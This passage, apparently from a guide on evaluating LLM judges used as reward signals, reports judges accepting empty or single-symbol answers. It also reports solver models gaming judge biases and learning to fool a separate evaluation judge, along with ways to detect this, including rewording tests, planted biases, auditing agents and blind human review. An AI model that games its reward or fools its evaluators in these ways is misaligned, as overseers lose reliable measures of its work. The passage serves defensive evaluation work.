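For essays or advice, designers can test the judge without an answer key by giving it responses that are certainly bad. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve a response of a single colon. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted lone symbols and empty openings such as "Thought process:" 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

Another good test is to reword answers without changing their content and see whether the reward changes. In one study, rewording removed 43% of the reward gained in training, so that part of the gain came from style. Designers can also deliberately give the judge a known bias and check whether their monitoring detects solvers exploiting it. In one such experiment, solvers began exploiting the biases after 68 to 478 steps, and an auditing agent that could not see the judge flagged all six affected runs.

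A stronger model can't safely replace an anchor. Gupta and Joshi describe solvers that were trained against reasoning judges and also learned to fool the separate judge meant to evaluate them. The scoring criteria can also be wrong. A strong judge applying a written rubric did not wrongly credit criteria more often as training went on, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

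People should compare answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which and without seeing the rubric used in training. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. People may prefer a wrong answer, so they should also verify individual claims or run any code where possible.
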